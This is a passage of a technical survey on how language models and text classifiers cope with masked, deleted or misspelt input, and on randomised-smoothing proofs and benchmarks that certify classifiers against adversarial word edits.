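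When Madsen and colleagues trained on masked examples only, without the intact half of the batch, the models lost accuracy on intact text and training often failed to converge. Training on both masked and intact examples was still sometimes unstable for the larger RoBERTa on two sets of artificial puzzles.

Madsen and colleagues also checked for drift with a statistical test that compares a masked text's internal states with those from masked validation data. The test often flagged masked texts as unusual after ordinary fine-tuning, but rarely did after masked fine-tuning. Unfamiliar masks were therefore a cause of the loss in these models, and masked fine-tuning could remove it. This was easier for RoBERTa because it had already been trained with [MASK]. Madsen and colleagues expect masked fine-tuning to be harder for next-token models, which would have to learn the symbol from scratch.

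### Missingness bias and a correction at the output

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias, the systematic shift in a model's answers, by comparing how often it gives each answer on damaged and on clean text. Let p(c) be the share of clean texts that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) the share of damaged texts. The missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two,

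B = Σ q(c) ln( q(c) / p(c) ),

summed over all classes. It is zero when the shares are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a classifier labels 500 of 1,000 film reviews positive and 500 negative. After random masking, it labels 800 of the same reviews positive and 200 negative. The bias is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19.

The formula uses only totals, so it can miss serious damage. If masking made the classifier swap every label, the totals would still be 500 and 500, and the bias would be zero. The formula can also penalise sensible behaviour. Suppose 60% of reviews are positive and a perfect classifier has to label them with every word masked. Its best policy is to answer "positive" every time, which is right 60% of the time but has a bias of 0.51. Guessing at random in the ratio 60 to 40 has a bias of zero, although it is right only 52% of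 the time.

Sridhar and colleagues' repair, MCal, leaves the model frozen and adjusts its logits, the raw scores that it gives to the possible answers before turning them into probabilities. If z is the list of logits, the corrected list is

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of offsets. For a question with four options, that makes 20 adjustable numbers, compared with 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B. They fit these numbers on pairs of clean and damaged texts, so that the corrected answer on the damaged text matches the model's own answer on the clean one. This doesn't require knowing the right answers. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optimum in which training could get stuck, so it finds the best correction of this form. They fit a separate correction for each rate of damage.

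They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, damaging 0% to 90% of the words. They compared MCal with three alternatives:

- retraining the model on text with half the words replaced
- deleting the words instead of replacing them
- blocking attention to them

Retraining left an average bias of 0.170 on MedQA and 0.152 on MedMCQA. If a model chose four options equally often on clean text, a bias of 0.17 would mean choosing one of them about 52% of the time on damaged text.

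Across eight medical datasets, which also included images and tables, Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal often left less bias than retraining or changing the architecture. Deleting the missing input or replacing it in other ways gave inconsistent results. Built-in support for missing inputs sometimes made the bias worse, although the examples come from a decision-tree program for tables, not from Llama. Part of MCal's advantage came from using a separate correction for each rate of damage, while retraining had to produce a single model for all rates. With a single correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

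Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial" artefact of a model's outputs, not a flaw deep in its representations. The fall in bias is weak evidence for this, because adjusting the outputs can correct the totals whatever caused the shift. In the example of the 1,000 reviews, subtracting a constant from the score for "positive" would move the 300 least confident positives back to "negative" and restore the 500/500 split. If the classifier had called those same 300 reviews negative before the masking, its accuracy recovers too. But if the masks have hidden the words that distinguished positive reviews from negative ones, the 300 are an arbitrary mixture of both, and correcting the totals does little to restore accuracy.

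Accuracy is therefore the better test of where the problem lies. On MedQA, MCal's accuracy was comparable to the uncorrected model's and somewhat better at each rate of damage. Some of the loss seems to arise at the output, where a simple adjustment can remove it. But a correction that uses only four scores can't restore a symptom missing from the question. MCal also needs access to the logits, which many commercial services don't provide.

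### Words broken into pieces

The typing-error studies couldn't fully separate the effect of unusual splitting from that of wrong letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of splitting by giving models correctly spelt questions with each character as its own token, so almost every token was unfamiliar in its context. The questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks on science and everyday knowledge.

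| Model | Accuracy lost, in points | Original tokens found in hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.5 to 7.8 | 96–97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.3 to 9.1 | 51–55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8 to 35.8 | 56–71% |

Gemma and Qwen lost surprisingly little performance from unusual splitting. In *Lexical Perturbations*, a Gemma-2-9B model lost more when typing errors affected only a tenth of the words. The comparison is rough because those benchmarks included mathematics, but unusual splitting alone seems to be a minor problem for some models, and wrong letters a larger one. Splitting alone did seriously harm the small Llama model.

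In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can read a word in pieces. They took words that normally form a single token, such as "cats", and split them artificially into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They then identified which token in the vocabulary the last piece's hidden state most resembled. By layer 15 of 32 in Llama2-7B, that token was the original whole word in over 80% of cases. When they misspelt the words, the figure was only about 40%, so misspelling impairs word recognition well beyond the effect of splitting.

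The model joins the pieces of a word in steps. In the first two layers, the last piece draws heavily on the earlier ones through attention. The feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes positions separately, then adds a representation of the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues saw this for 85% of the words they examined. In later layers, the last piece largely stops drawing on the earlier ones.

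In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found matching evidence in two Llama models. They trained simple classifiers to identify a token and the ones just before it from that token's hidden state. The classifiers stopped working in the early layers at the last token of a split word or a name such as "Star Wars", but kept working elsewhere. This fits the idea that the model replaces its record of the pieces with a representation of the whole.

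To test whether the model uses the words found in its hidden states, Yang and colleagues removed them. From a chosen layer onwards, they took the hidden states at the positions of a word's characters and subtracted the component that pointed towards that word. Accuracy fell substantially when they began in the early layers and hardly at all when they began late. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the early layers reduced both word recovery and accuracy. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the original tokens early on and most of the rest too late to help, which may be why it did worse than Qwen despite its higher peak recovery. Yang and colleagues caution that no single feature of the models' design explains the differences between model families.

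### Neurons and heads that respond to typing errors

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the components that handle typing errors. They gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word defined, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only the definitions that each model got right, then inserted a stray character into the word that mattered most, turning "young" into "youneg", for example.

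The tokeniser splits the misspelling "youneg" into "you" and "neg", so as a control they also ran the correctly spelt word, "young", split into "y" and "oung". For each neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward network), they took its average activation on the misspelt text and subtracted the higher of its averages on the intact and the split text. They defined the 0.5% of neurons with the largest difference as typo neurons. They chose typo heads similarly, keeping the 1.5% of attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) whose attention pattern changed most.

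They then switched off components by setting a neuron's output or a head's attention scores to zero, and compared this with switching off the same number of randomly chosen ones. The figures are the percentages of words that three sizes of Gemma 2 identified correctly.

| Switched off | 2B clean | 2B typo | 9B clean | 9B typo | 27B clean | 27B typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 86 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 95 |
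| Random neurons | 98 | 87 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 94 |
| Typo neurons | 84 | 73 | 93 | 90 | 96 | 91 |
| Random heads | 87 | 80 | 80 | 76 | 35 | 33 |
| Typo heads | 81 | 75 | 89 | 81 | 69 | 67 |

Typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but they don't seem to be specific to typing errors. Switching them off lowered the smallest model's score by 16 points on clean text and 13 on misspelt text, the middle model's by 7 and 3, and the largest model's by 4 on both. If these neurons mainly repaired misspellings, the loss should have been larger on misspelt text. Tsuji and colleagues accept that they probably also handle grammar and word forms in general.

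The results for heads are harder to interpret. In the two larger models, removing random heads reduced performance more than removing typo heads. The largest model lost 65 points on clean text when 22 random heads were removed, perhaps because that draw included a few essential heads. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

Tsuji and colleagues also describe how the role of typo neurons varies with depth. Gemma 2 has many in the early layers, where models join pieces into words. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have more of theirs in the late layers, which turn internal representations back into tokens. They suggest that both groups of neurons rely on nearby characters and that either can correct typos. All the models have many typo neurons in the middle layers, which draw on the wider context. In Gemma 2, more of the typo neurons at 20% to 40% of the network's depth were active when the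 model answered correctly despite the error.

The roles assigned to these layers are based largely on earlier research on how networks process clean text. The tests switched off typo neurons at all depths together, so they don't show what the neurons at each depth contribute.

Garg and Beck have more direct evidence on depth. They ran a damaged text through a model, replaced the hidden states at chosen positions with those from the clean text, and measured how much the score for the right answer changed. In the first layer of their 10-layer model, replacing a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as replacing an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacing intact positions had more effect, and near the final layer almost all the effect came from replacing the last position, where the model produces its answer. Pretrained models showed the same pattern with replaced and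 misspelt words.

The effect of damage thus spreads early from the damaged word to the rest of the text, which suggests that a remedy also has to act early. Because the researchers supplied the clean states, the experiment shows where the damage matters at each depth, but not how a model repairs it unaided. Switching off most or all of the heads in any one layer of the small model hardly changed its accuracy on average, so no single layer's heads seem essential to recovery.

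Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier to predict from the first layer's hidden states whether a model would answer a damaged question wrongly. The 10% of questions it rated riskiest contained between 16% and 33% of all failures, and a system could ask the user to retype those questions. Garg and Beck pooled questions with different rates of damage, so some of the classifier's success may come from recognising the most damaged questions.

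### Context stored on small words and punctuation

Some tokens may matter more for the information a model stores on them than for their meaning. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to rebuild the preceding text from the hidden states of one token. The copy did best with articles, other determiners and punctuation marks, and worst with nouns. This held for models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

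They then removed such tokens from the questions in two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Removed | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Articles | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Punctuation | 41.9% | 35.9% |
| Function words | 36.5% | 33.1% |
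| Function words and punctuation | 35.1% | 30.7% |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 40.3% | 36.0% |

Removing function words and punctuation together lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on MMLU and 4 to 10 on BABILong across the four models tested. Llama-3-8B lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, which scores 25% on MMLU. Even the removals that GPT-4o classified as harmless lowered every model's score by 2 to 6 points.

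Razzhigaev and colleagues take this as confirmation that models store context on these tokens. The result is consistent with that, but deleting function words also removes information ("in the box" and "on the box" become the same) and leaves text unlike anything in training. They didn't run a control that removed an equal number of other words. Having GPT-4o judge what was safe to remove doesn't fully solve the problem either. On BABILong, its removals hurt the performance of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly more than removing all function words and punctuation did, so it may have cut something that mattered.

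Setting hidden states to zero avoids these problems because the input text stays intact. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in the later layers of GPT-2, the hidden states of full stops and question marks were both sufficient and necessary: performance stayed high when all the others were set to zero, and collapsed when only these were. By those layers, GPT-2 seems to have stored the information required for the task on the punctuation. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was both sufficient and necessary only in the first layer. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in three layers, but not both sufficient and necessary in any layer. At least one model therefore stores information on punctuation, but this isn't a general rule.

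Masking a token after the model has processed the text isn't equivalent to deleting it beforehand. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026), a study of recorded speech, compares the two methods in BERT on the most influential word in each utterance. The results agreed moderately on sentiment strength and only weakly on class probabilities. Masking after processing leaves traces of the word in its neighbours, while deletion removes those traces but also shifts every later word to a new position. Because both change at once, the comparison can't show how much harm the shift in position causes on its own.

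### Models trained on masks

*Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) shows that masks can cause problems even for masked diffusion models, which are trained on them, so unfamiliar placeholders are not the only problem with masking. These models write by filling in masks, so a user has to add a block of masks after the question to make room for the answer. Piskorz and colleagues tested whether the size of that block matters when it shouldn't.

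The questions needed a one-token answer, such as the letter of the only adjective among three words. The prompt contained 10 worked examples of the task, mixed with 40 examples of an unrelated task about numbers. Only the first mask counted towards the score, so the extra masks had no bearing on the question. Adding enough of them still lowered LLaDA-8B's accuracy by up to 23 points in the base version and 27 in the instruction-tuned version. Adding full stops instead lowered accuracy by at most 3 and 10 points respectively, so repetition and length account for only a small part of the fall. The harm generally grew with the number of irrelevant examples, which suggests that the masks interfere with finding the relevant ones.

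One possible reason is that LLaDA's general training masks tokens at random positions, so the model rarely sees an intact prompt followed by a solid block of masks. If five tokens out of ten are masked, only one of the 252 equally likely arrangements has all five at the end, and the odds are far lower in longer texts. This can't be the full explanation, because the instruction-following version was trained on intact questions with masked answers and lost just as much. Because randomised smoothing also scatters its masks, the result may not carry over to it.

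Oversensitivity to masks is another possible cause of the loss, but it doesn't always lead to wrong answers. In LLaDA's base version, the score for the right answer was on average almost 50 times as sensitive to a small change in an extra mask as to one in an ordinary token. Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from the next-token model Qwen2.5-7B, showed a similar imbalance but lost only 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks.

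The most convincing explanation for the loss is that ordinary diffusion training doesn't require a model to make the same prediction when the number of masks changes. Piskorz and colleagues added this requirement by giving LLaDA two copies of each question with different numbers of extra masks, and penalising differences between its predictions as well as wrong answers. After about 1,200 training steps, accuracy depended much less on the number of masks. Training on the same data without the penalty for differences didn't have this effect, so familiarity with the extra masks was not enough.

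Accuracy also recovered without retraining when the model filled in the extra masks gradually, over 40 steps, especially when it started with its highest-confidence predictions. This removes the distraction by replacing the masks with text, but it loses much of the speed that diffusion models gain from filling in many tokens at once.

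## Proofs: how random masking and deletion yield a guarantee

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) calculate in *RS-Del*, the forerunner of *CERT-ED*, that checking every way of altering up to 128 bytes of a file would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of a classifier. Randomised smoothing can cover the same edits with a few thousand runs, because it compares probabilities instead of checking each edit. If random damage often turns the original and the attacked text into the same copies, the classifier's votes on the damaged copies of each text must be similar, whatever the attacker changed.

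### From pixels to words

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the guarantee for images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They add Gaussian noise (random amounts that follow a bell curve) to every pixel in each copy of an image. With two classes, no change smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) can alter the winning class, where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the clean vote share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 97.7%, R is 1. A change of that size could alter one pixel by all 255 levels of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The theorem holds however the base classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

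Gaussian noise can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't be added directly to tokens, because they are not quantities. It can be added to the tokens' embeddings, but the radius would then be a distance between embeddings, not a number of edits. The formula also applies only to inputs of the same size, so it doesn't cover inserting a word, which makes a text longer.

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) hides random pixels instead of adding noise to them. The guarantee holds as long as the attacker changes no more than a certain number of pixels, however much each one changes. The same approach works for text because hiding a word requires no arithmetic on it.

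### The masking certificate

Suppose an attacker has substituted d tokens in a text, and we mask each token independently with probability β. If we apply the same random mask pattern to the original and attacked texts, the masks cover all d changed positions with probability β^d. In that case the two masked texts are identical, so the base classifier gives both the same answer.

In the remaining patterns, at least one changed token is visible. We know nothing about how the base classifier reacts to it, so we assume the worst, which is that every one of these copies voted for the winning answer before the attack and none does afterwards. These patterns have a total probability of 1 − β^d, so the attack can't remove a larger share of the vote than that:

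attacked vote share ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

Chen and colleagues prove the bound in this form in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. The answer is safe as long as the right-hand side stays above the decision threshold τ.

For example, a classifier might label 950 of 1,000 copies "negative" when 90% of the tokens in each copy are masked. If the attacker changes two words, both are hidden in about 810 copies and at least one is visible in the other 190. Even if all 190 switch from "negative" to "positive", 760 are still labelled "negative". The table continues the calculation for β = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95.

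| Substitutions | Chance that masks hide them all | Guaranteed vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 60.6% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 48.1% |

With a threshold of one half, the certified radius is 5. Solving the inequality for d gives the radius directly as

r = ⌊ log(1 + τ − p_A) / log β ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the bound lands exactly on the threshold, the vote could be a tie.)

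At a masking rate of 25%, the same vote share certifies nothing, because a single changed word is visible in 75% of the copies and the guaranteed share is only 20%. Heavier masking hides the attacker's words more often, but it also hides evidence the base classifier needs, so p_A usually falls. At 90% masking, the vote share must exceed 60% to certify even one substitution.

### The ceiling for a perfect base classifier

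Suppose the base classifier gives the winning answer on every damaged copy, so that p_A = 1. The guaranteed share is then β^d, and the radius is the largest d for which β^d is above the threshold of 0.5.

| Masking rate | Largest possible radius | β^d at that radius | β^d with one more edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 0.512 | 0.410 |
| 90% | 6 | 0.531 | 0.478 |
| 95% | 13 | 0.513 | 0.488 |

Better training can't raise this ceiling. A longer text can raise it only indirectly, by leaving enough visible words for the base classifier to cope with a higher masking rate. At masking rates of 50% or below, the ceiling is zero. A radius of 100 would require masking about 99.3% of the words, which leaves an average of seven visible in a 1,000-word document.

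A lower decision threshold raises the ceiling for one of the answers. Chen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.000046 for a detector of harmful prompts, so the smoothed detector flags a prompt if only about five damaged copies in 100,000 look harmful. At a masking rate of 25%, this raises the ceiling for "harmful" from zero to seven substitutions, because 0.25⁷ is about 0.000061, which is still above the threshold. The drawback is that the detector flags a harmless prompt unless almost every damaged copy looks harmless, and harmless prompts can't get a certificate at this masking rate. In *RS-Del*, which certifies malware detectors, Huang and colleagues accept a similar trade-off because attackers gain little by making a harmless file look malicious.

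### Masking a fixed share of the words

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) adapted Levine and Feizi's method to text in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. Their version, RanMASK, masks a fixed share of the words in every copy instead of deciding separately for each word. If a text has h words and k stay visible, the probability that at least one of d changed words is visible is

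Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of h.

In a 40-word text with four words visible, the probability that all five changed words are masked is 57.3%, compared with 59.0% when each word has an independent 90% chance of being masked. The probability is lower because each mask that covers a changed word leaves one fewer for the others. The difference is larger in short texts. With one word visible out of ten, all five changed words are masked exactly half the time, so the ceiling is four substitutions instead of the six that independent masking would give.

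RanMASK also uses a correction factor, q. The basic proof assumes that every copy showing a changed word had voted for the winning answer before the attack. If only a fraction q of those copies did, the attack can remove at most qΔ of the vote, and the bound improves to p_A − qΔ. Levine and Feizi's certificate amounts to setting q to 1.

This refinement is valid if q is known for the words that the attacker changes, but the attacker chooses those words. Zeng and colleagues estimated q by averaging over random positions, found it almost equal to p_A on two datasets, and then used p_A in its place. An average over random positions doesn't bound the worst case, and an attacker is likely to choose the words that make the base classifier right when it sees them.

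A constructed example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a 40-word review has four words visible per copy and a clean vote share of 80%. Using p_A for q gives a guaranteed share of 51.6% after four substitutions, so RanMASK would certify a radius of 4. Now suppose that four words reveal the review's sentiment. The base classifier is always right when it sees any of them, which happens in 35.5% of copies, and is right in 69% of the rest, giving the required 80% overall. An attacker who replaces those four words with misleading ones can make the classifier wrong on all of the 35.5%, which cuts the right answer's vote share to 44.5%. Setting q = 1 gives a proven certified radius of 3.

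Zeng and colleagues also argue that a few visible attacked words are often not enough to fool a classifier. They may well be right, which would make the smoothed classifier more robust in practice than its radius indicates. The proof doesn't use this argument, because it assumes that the attack could change the classifier's output on any copy with a visible changed word.

### Why random deletion covers every kind of edit

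Masking keeps each token in its place, so its certificate covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions, which shift every later token. Random deletion closes the gaps, so the shortened copy doesn't record where its tokens originally stood. Huang and colleagues show in *RS-Del* that randomly deleting tokens is enough on its own to protect against insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Suppose the attacker turns "the film was not good" into "the new film was not good". The random deletion removes "new" with probability β, and what remains then has the same distribution as a randomly damaged copy of the original. If the attacker inserts r words, the deletion removes all of them with probability β^r, so the winning answer keeps at least β^r × p_A of the vote.

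If the attacker deletes "not" instead, every damaged copy of the attacked text could also have come from the original, with "not" removed by random deletion. Copies that lose "not" this way make up a share β of the original's copies. Even if they included all the votes against the winning answer, those votes would make up at most (1 − p_A)/β of the attacked text's vote. If the attacker makes r deletions, the limit is (1 − p_A)/β^r.

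If an attacker replaces "film" with "movie", the copies match only when deletion removes "film" from the original and "movie" from the attacked text. Both copies are then made by deleting words at random from "the was not good", the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. By the same argument as for masking, the winning answer keeps at least p_A − (1 − β^r) of the vote after r substitutions.

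These are the radii for a deletion rate of 90%, a vote share of 95% and a threshold of one half:

| What the attacker may do to the original text | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Delete words only | 21 |
| Insert words only | 6 |
| Substitute words only | 5 |
| Any mixture of the three | 5 |

The last two rows agree because, for a given number of edits, the bound is lowest when all of them are substitutions. The general edit-distance radius therefore has the same formula as for masking, ⌊log(1 + τ − p_A) / log β⌋, with β as the deletion rate. The ceilings of 3, 6 and 13 edits also apply. For the same rate and vote share, deletion certifies at least as many substitutions as masking a fixed share of the words with q = 1, and it also covers insertions and deletions. The base classifier takes less time to run because deletion shortens the texts.

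The first two rows swap if we certify a received text, which an attacker may already have altered. We then consider what the original might have been, and recovering it means deleting the words that the attacker inserted.

With more than two classes, the winner may not need half the vote. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues use the gap between the winner's share and the runner-up's. By their bounds, r edits can take at most 1 − β^r from the winner and, when all the edits are substitutions, add at most the same amount to the runner-up. The radius is

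r = ⌊ log(1 − (p_A − p_B)/2) / log β ⌋,

where p_B is the runner-up's share. With two classes this gives 5 in the example above, as before. If the winner has 55% and the runner-up 15%, with the rest spread over other classes, the radius at a deletion rate of 90% is 2. Requiring half the vote would have given zero.

### The worst base classifier

These bounds use only one or two of the base classifier's vote shares on the clean text. Chen and colleagues look more generally for the classifier that does worst on the attacked text among all those with a given clean vote share. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag to a set weight with items chosen by value.

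Each possible damaged copy has a weight, which is the probability that the original text produces it, and a value, which is the probability that the attacked text does. The worst classifier gives the winning answer on copies whose weights add up to p_A and whose total value is as low as possible. To find it, we sort the copies by the ratio of value to weight and take them from the lowest ratio upwards until the weights reach p_A, counting only a fraction of the last copy if necessary. The total value of the copies taken is the guaranteed vote share on the attacked text.

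Masking produces only two kinds of copy. Those that show an original word at a changed position have a ratio of zero, since the attacked text no longer contains that word there. Those that hide every changed position have a ratio of one. With β = 0.9 and five substitutions, the first kind makes up 41.0% of copies of the original text. The worst classifier is right on all of them, which adds nothing to its vote share on the attacked text. The other 54.0 points of its 95% vote share have to come from the second kind, and these count in full on the attacked text. This is the same bound as the masking formula gives. No better bound follows from p_A alone, because the procedure constructs a classifier that has the given p_A and exactly meets this bound.

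The approach builds on earlier work. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) grouped damaged inputs with the same ratio, so that a program can work through a limited number of groups instead of every possible input. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) connected the problem to statistical testing. The harder it is for the best possible test to tell whether a single damaged copy came from the original or the attacked text, the less the votes can differ between the two texts. For images with Gaussian noise, sorting by the same ratio produces Cohen and colleagues' formula, and the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the attack.

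Deletion is harder to fit into this scheme. The same short copy can arise in several ways (a lone "the" could have come from any "the" in the text), which makes the ratios hard to compute across all possible edits. For this reason, Huang and colleagues used the common-subsequence argument in *RS-Del*, which gives a bound that may be lower than the true worst case. The guarantee still holds, but the real radius could be larger.

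Chen and colleagues also consider base classifiers that always give the same yes-or-no answer to the same copy, which rules out splitting an item. The bound can then be slightly higher, but the improvement is at most the probability of a single damaged copy and can take exponentially long to find, so they used the simpler version in their experiments.

### Random replacement

A smoothed classifier can also replace tokens with random ones instead of masking them. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, each token changes with probability β, and every other token in the vocabulary is equally likely to replace it. The attacked text can then produce any copy that the original can, because a random replacement may restore a word that the attacker removed. Copies that show such a word therefore contribute something to the guarantee, whereas under masking they contributed nothing.

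How much they add depends on vocabulary size. The table gives the guaranteed vote share after one substitution when the clean vote share is 95% and β is 60%.

| Method | Vocabulary | Guaranteed vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4 (letters of DNA) | 90% |
| Replacement | 256 (values of a byte) | 55.2% |
| Replacement | 50,000 (tokens) | 55.001% |
| Masking | Any | 55% |

A random replacement restores the original letter 20% of the time when the vocabulary has four letters, but restores the original token only about once in 83,000 tries when it has 50,000 tokens, and replacement's advantage over masking nearly disappears. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same vote share, replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking if β is at most 1 − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. They also prove that the two certificates converge as V grows.

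The two methods also differ when the clean vote share is exactly 100%. Masking then guarantees only β^d, whereas replacement guarantees 100% after any number of substitutions. The replacement guarantee has little practical value, because replacement can turn a text into any other text of the same length, and a perfect vote would therefore mean that the base classifier gives the same answer to every text of that length.

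Equal vote shares are also unlikely in practice, because a mask shows the base classifier which words are missing, whereas a random word looks like part of the text and may mislead the classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 16 pixels by hiding pixels, compared with 1 pixel for the random replacement method in *Tight Certificates*, which suggests that this difference matters.

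### Estimating the clean vote share

Every formula so far needs p_A, which can rarely be calculated exactly. A 40-word text has about a trillion possible mask patterns, and the base classifier would have to classify the text under each one. The smoothed classifier instead draws a random sample of masked copies and computes a lower bound on p_A that holds with a chosen confidence. Since a smaller p_A never gives a larger radius, using the lower bound doesn't overstate the radius as long as the bound holds.

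The lower bound on the true share is simplest to calculate when all the sampled copies agree. If the true share is p, the chance that n copies all agree is pⁿ. For 99% confidence, the bound is the value of p that makes this chance 1%, which is 0.01^(1/n). With 1,000 agreeing copies, the bound is about 0.995, because any lower share would produce a unanimous sample less than 1% of the time. When some copies disagree, the Clopper–Pearson method applies the same reasoning to the number that agree. If 950 out of 1,000 agree, the 99% lower bound is about 0.93, and the radius at a masking rate of 90% is still 5.

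With a threshold of one half, a fairly small sample is enough to reach the ceilings:

| Agreeing copies | 99% lower bound on p_A | Radius at 80% | Radius at 90% | Radius at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.631 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 3 | 6 | 13 |

Lower thresholds need much larger samples. With Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.000046 and a masking rate of 25%, 1,000 agreeing copies certify three substitutions and a million certify seven.

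Huang and colleagues draw two separate samples, one to choose the answer and another to bound its vote share. Reusing the first sample would tend to overstate the share of an answer that did well in it by chance. *CERT-ED* uses 1,000 copies to choose the answer and 4,000 to bound its share, at 95% confidence. If the bound is below the threshold, the procedure in *RS-Del* gives no answer.

The failure probability, 1% in the example above, is the chance that an unrepresentative sample put the lower bound above the true vote share, not the chance that an attack will succeed. If the bound is correct, no attack within the radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer. If the bound is too high, the radius may be too large, and a particular attack might then succeed every time.

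This probability applies to each text separately. Chen and colleagues certify 50 prompts at 99% confidence each, without adjusting for the number of prompts, so the chance that all 50 bounds are correct could be as low as about 60%. Reducing the failure probability to 0.02% per prompt would raise that chance to at least 99%. When 1,000 copies all agree, this change would lower the bound only from 0.995 to 0.991.

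The certificate also applies to the vote over all possible copies, while a working system takes a vote over only a sample of them each time it classifies a text. In the earlier example, the guaranteed share after five substitutions is 54%. If an attack pushes the share down that far, a vote over 1,000 copies will give the wrong result about once in 200 runs, and a vote over 100 copies about once in five.

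## Certification benchmarks: text classifiers trained on damaged text

The proofs set an upper limit on the certified radius at each rate of damage, but a classifier gets close to that limit only if it gives the same label to almost all the damaged copies of an input. Researchers therefore fine-tune the base classifier on text damaged in the same way. Benchmarks measure the resulting radius on real tasks and the loss of accuracy on clean text.

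### Synonym swaps and masked words

In 2020 Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu published SAFER, one of the first methods to apply randomised smoothing to text. SAFER makes each copy of the input by replacing words with random synonyms from a fixed list. Its guarantee covers swaps between synonyms on that list, such as "film" to "movie", but not inserted or mistyped words.

In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) reran SAFER with BERT on 500 texts from each of three datasets. They report certified accuracy, the share of texts that a method both classifies correctly and certifies. This definition sets no minimum radius, so a text counts even if its guarantee covers only a very small change. On IMDB film reviews, SAFER reached 86.4% with the smallest of three synonym sets and 75.8% with the largest. On AG News, which contains short news items on four topics, the corresponding figures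 were 92.0% and 87.2%.

Zeng and colleagues object that a defender can't know in advance how an attacker will choose synonyms. RanMASK avoids the problem because masking covers any substitution, including a typing error. They certified over half of the texts against changes to any five words on AG News, and to any two on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Five may be slightly too high, because their correction factor can overstate the radius. When Huang and colleagues later compared RanMASK with CERT-ED on AG News, RanMASK's highest median radius was four.

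### Deleting 80% to 95% of the words

To test CERT-ED, which deletes words instead of masking them, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa separately for each of five datasets and each deletion rate. Besides AG News and IMDB, they used SpamAssassin (emails), LUN (unreliable news) and SatNews (satirical news), because spammers and publishers of false stories have a reason to attack a classifier, while hardly anyone gains from disguising a news item's topic.

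For each dataset, they compared rates of 80%, 90% and 95% and highlight one as the best. The last column below is the radius that a perfect base classifier would reach at the highlighted rate.

| Dataset | Average words | Clean accuracy, unsmoothed | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy, smoothed | Median radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 80% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 90% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
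| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 90% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 90% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 95% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

Smoothing lowered accuracy on clean text by between 0.2 and 5.2 points. Huang and colleagues give the same range for RanMASK, but by their own figures its accuracy fell by 6.6 points on IMDB.

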